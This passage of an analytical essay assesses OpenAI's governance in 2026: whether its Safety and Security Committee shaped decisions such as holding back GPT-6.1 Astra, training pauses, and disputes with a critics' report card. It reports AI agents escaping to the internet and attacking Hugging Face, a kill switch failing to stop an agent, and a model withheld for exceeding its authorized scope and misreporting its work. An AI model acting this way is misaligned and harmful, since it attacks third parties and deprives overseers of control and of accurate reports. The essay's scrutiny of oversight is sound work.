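On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. NPR reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns.

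Managers appear to have made this decision on their staff's advice. That is encouraging, because it means the researchers' objections reached someone willing to act on them. The committee can halt a release even if it falls within the company's risk thresholds, and that right might have been useful here because the problem was the model's behavior. No public statement suggests that the committee used that right or needed to.

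The decision also probably cost OpenAI less than withholding GPT-6 Astra would have, because the company was already selling that model. Sam Altman had recently joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

On the day of that meeting, OpenAI added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card. The appendix covered "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. The committee's power covers "AI systems" as well as models, so the committee could have required safeguards for dots or stopped their release. But managers might not have counted a product built on an existing model as a major release, and so might not have briefed the committee on it.

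The table sets out what is public about each decision.

| Decision | Who appears to have made it | Known part of the committee | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two delays before May 2026 | The committee requested them | Formal requests, according to its chair | It acted, though possibly before the restructuring |
| Resuming cybersecurity tests in July | OpenAI staff | None | Nothing is public |
| New controls after the attack | Managers | Oversight of the review and regular briefings | Managers acted and informed it |
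| Two-week training pause and longer hold on large runs | "We" | None stated, though the briefings may have covered them | Nothing is public |
| Restarting a large training run on 28 August | "We" | None stated | Nothing is public |
| Releasing GPT-6 Astra | "We", under the company's framework | None stated, though the memorandum suggests it had to approve | Nothing is public |
| Pausing training in September | "We" | None stated | Nothing is public |
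| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Managers, after researchers raised concerns | None stated | Nothing is public |

### What the pauses and the silence can prove

OpenAI's decision to stop training after the July attack is not evidence that the nonprofit, or anyone else, could have forced it to stop. Its managers had their own reasons. Their systems had flaws that agents could exploit again, several states were asking questions, and a second attack would have been very hard to explain to investors before a stock market listing. A company with no nonprofit above it might have done the same.

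To find out whether the nonprofit has real power, one would need a case in which managers wanted to go ahead and the committee refused. Restarts and releases are more likely than pauses to produce such a disagreement. Suppose the committee had thought in late August that the new training requirements were too weak. It would have had to claim authority over a training run, which OpenAI could have disputed, and win a vote in which most members also sat on the company's board. Doubts about the restart would have been reasonable, since OpenAI paused training again about a month later. (This does not prove that the restart was a mistake, because the agents may have misbehaved before it.)

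OpenAI's silence about the committee doesn't show that the committee was idle. Boards usually deliberate in private. With several states demanding its records, OpenAI's lawyers would also have advised against publishing who knew what and when. For example, the two delays came to light when Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit. Someone relying on OpenAI's announcements could easily have concluded that the committee had never asked for a delay.

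The committee may also influence decisions without formally making them. If managers expect it to reject a model, they may hold the model back themselves. GPT-6.1 Astra could be an example. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether managers are anticipating the committee's objections or ignoring it.

Still, the silence makes it somewhat more likely that the committee played a small part, though lawyers' caution could also explain it. OpenAI mentioned the committee's oversight in July, when it needed to reassure people, and had at least as much reason to do so in September, when it was releasing its first Critical model. A sentence recording the committee's approval would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker.

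### The five tests

In November 2025, just after the restructuring closed, Not For Private Gain listed five ways to tell over the next year whether OpenAI was using its new structure to serve the mission. OpenAI has clearly passed one of these tests.

The group wanted directors who sit on both boards to take their dual loyalties seriously, and it encouraged OpenAI to explain in its public reports how they were doing so. It also wrote that the directors might find it too difficult to separate their loyalties, in which case the important test would be whether the board could recognise and resolve the problem. In July 2026 the nonprofit appointed two more people to both boards. The directors may be handling individual conflicts well in private, but the board has not reduced the number of people who face them. Ellen Aprill, the law professor who wrote about OpenAI's structure in 2024, told Stokel-Walker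 that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

OpenAI met the test of appointing an independent director with relevant expertise when Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the safety committee. But he joined six days after GPT-6 Astra, the year's most important release, so he had no vote on it. He was on the committee when OpenAI paused training in September and when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

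The group also wanted the nonprofit to have a chief executive independent of the company and with deep expertise in AI safety. Unlike part-time directors, who can't easily do these things, a chief executive could use the nonprofit's rights to information every day, hire staff for the committee and raise problems between board meetings. There is little sign that anyone holds that role, and the hires the nonprofit had announced by September 2026 were for other work. The people who spoke publicly about the year's safety decisions, such as Jain and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, worked for the company.

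The test of whether the SSC has enough resources matters most for stopping a dangerous model, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI has passed it. Not For Private Gain called for full-time staff and outside experts. The work that may have reached the committee in September 2026 shows why it would need them. In about a month, OpenAI restarted a large training run, released its first Critical model, reported more safety incidents, added two further models to Astra's system card, paused training, held back GPT-6.1 Astra and introduced dots. One of the committee's part-time members joined partway through this period.

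OpenAI's monitoring system alerts staff who can shut down a training run or test, and they, rather than the committee, are the right people to stop an agent in the middle of an attack. The committee's job is to find out whether such arrangements work, which requires people who can test them. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before resigning, has pointed to a recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He argued that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they emerge. A committee that relies on the company's briefings will probably have the same weakness, because it tends to hear about a problem after the company has recognised it.

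OpenAI's record on public disclosure is mixed. It published a technical report on the attack, cooperated with METR and Redwood's separate investigation, and admitted unflattering facts about Astra. But it has disclosed much more about its models than about its people. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contained essentially none of the models' verbatim reasoning and none of the employees' reasoning. The lack of employees' reasoning matters more for governance, because without it nobody outside OpenAI can tell who decided to resume the tests in July, or why.

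Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has also had trouble getting information from OpenAI. In a letter published by his office, he called the company's reply to his questions "insufficient" because it had not released the logs he had requested. OpenAI may have security reasons for withholding raw logs, but those reasons don't apply to most of what Not For Private Gain requested, such as the terms of the nonprofit's warrant and the 2024 document that defines the committee's powers, neither of which OpenAI has released.

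### The OpenAI Report Card

The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of OpenAI and published in October 2026, assesses the company's first year under its agreement with California. The critics call a May 2026 letter to Attorney General Rob Bonta their own, which suggests they are from EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that wrote to him that month. They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". They were harsher about safety, but several of their safety claims need correcting.

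The coalition's most important error was writing that the memorandum requires the nonprofit "to properly staff and resource" the Safety and Security Committee. The memorandum only entitles the nonprofit to staff and technology from the company. The coalition cited Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement, but the group had described staffing as a signal of good intentions, not an obligation. The statement also came too early to show whether the committee had enough staff in 2026.

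The memorandum doesn't include a staffing requirement for the committee, so Bonta can't enforce one. He could argue that directors who left the committee unable to do its job had breached their duty of care, but he would have to show that its resources were seriously inadequate. That would be much harder than showing that OpenAI had broken a term of the memorandum.

The coalition also wrote that OpenAI had dissolved four internal safety teams since the restructuring, but its fuller account spreads the closures over roughly two years, starting with the Superalignment team in May 2024. The coalition dated the last closure, of the Preparedness team, to "right before" the Hugging Face attack. But Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, which relies on a *Financial Times* report, dates it to the end of July, after the attack.

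OpenAI denies disbanding the Preparedness team, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the *Financial Times* is right, the later date is arguably worse for OpenAI, because it would have broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks just after its models had attacked another company. Engadget reported that senior staff in other teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk. The change could affect the SSC, which presumably relies on these risk assessments when it reviews a model.

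The coalition's claim that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is true only of the nonprofit's tax filing. The coalition also wrote that the agreement and the law require OpenAI to put the mission ahead of profits, but the company's directors have to do so only on safety and security issues.

One of the coalition's mistakes favored OpenAI. The coalition wrote that the agents had escaped "undetected", but an OpenAI team had noticed some of them reaching the internet weeks before the attack. Better monitoring might have been enough of a fix if nobody had noticed, but OpenAI also has to explain why the warning didn't reach people who could act on it.

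The coalition was right that OpenAI's reforms since the attack are mostly voluntary. It noted that OpenAI had written to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking for stronger rules under the state's AI safety law, including shutdown controls and independent audits. OpenAI deserves some credit for asking, but it could adopt both without waiting for a law. The nonprofit could also use its existing rights to information to ask for an independent audit of the company's safety work.

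The coalition's broader conclusion was that a year of OpenAI's behaviour had proved it was never realistic to expect the company to put its mission ahead of profit. That goes too far, because pausing training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra must have delayed the company's work and probably cost it money, even if it had commercial reasons for caution. But the coalition could fairly reply that OpenAI has not credited either decision to the nonprofit.
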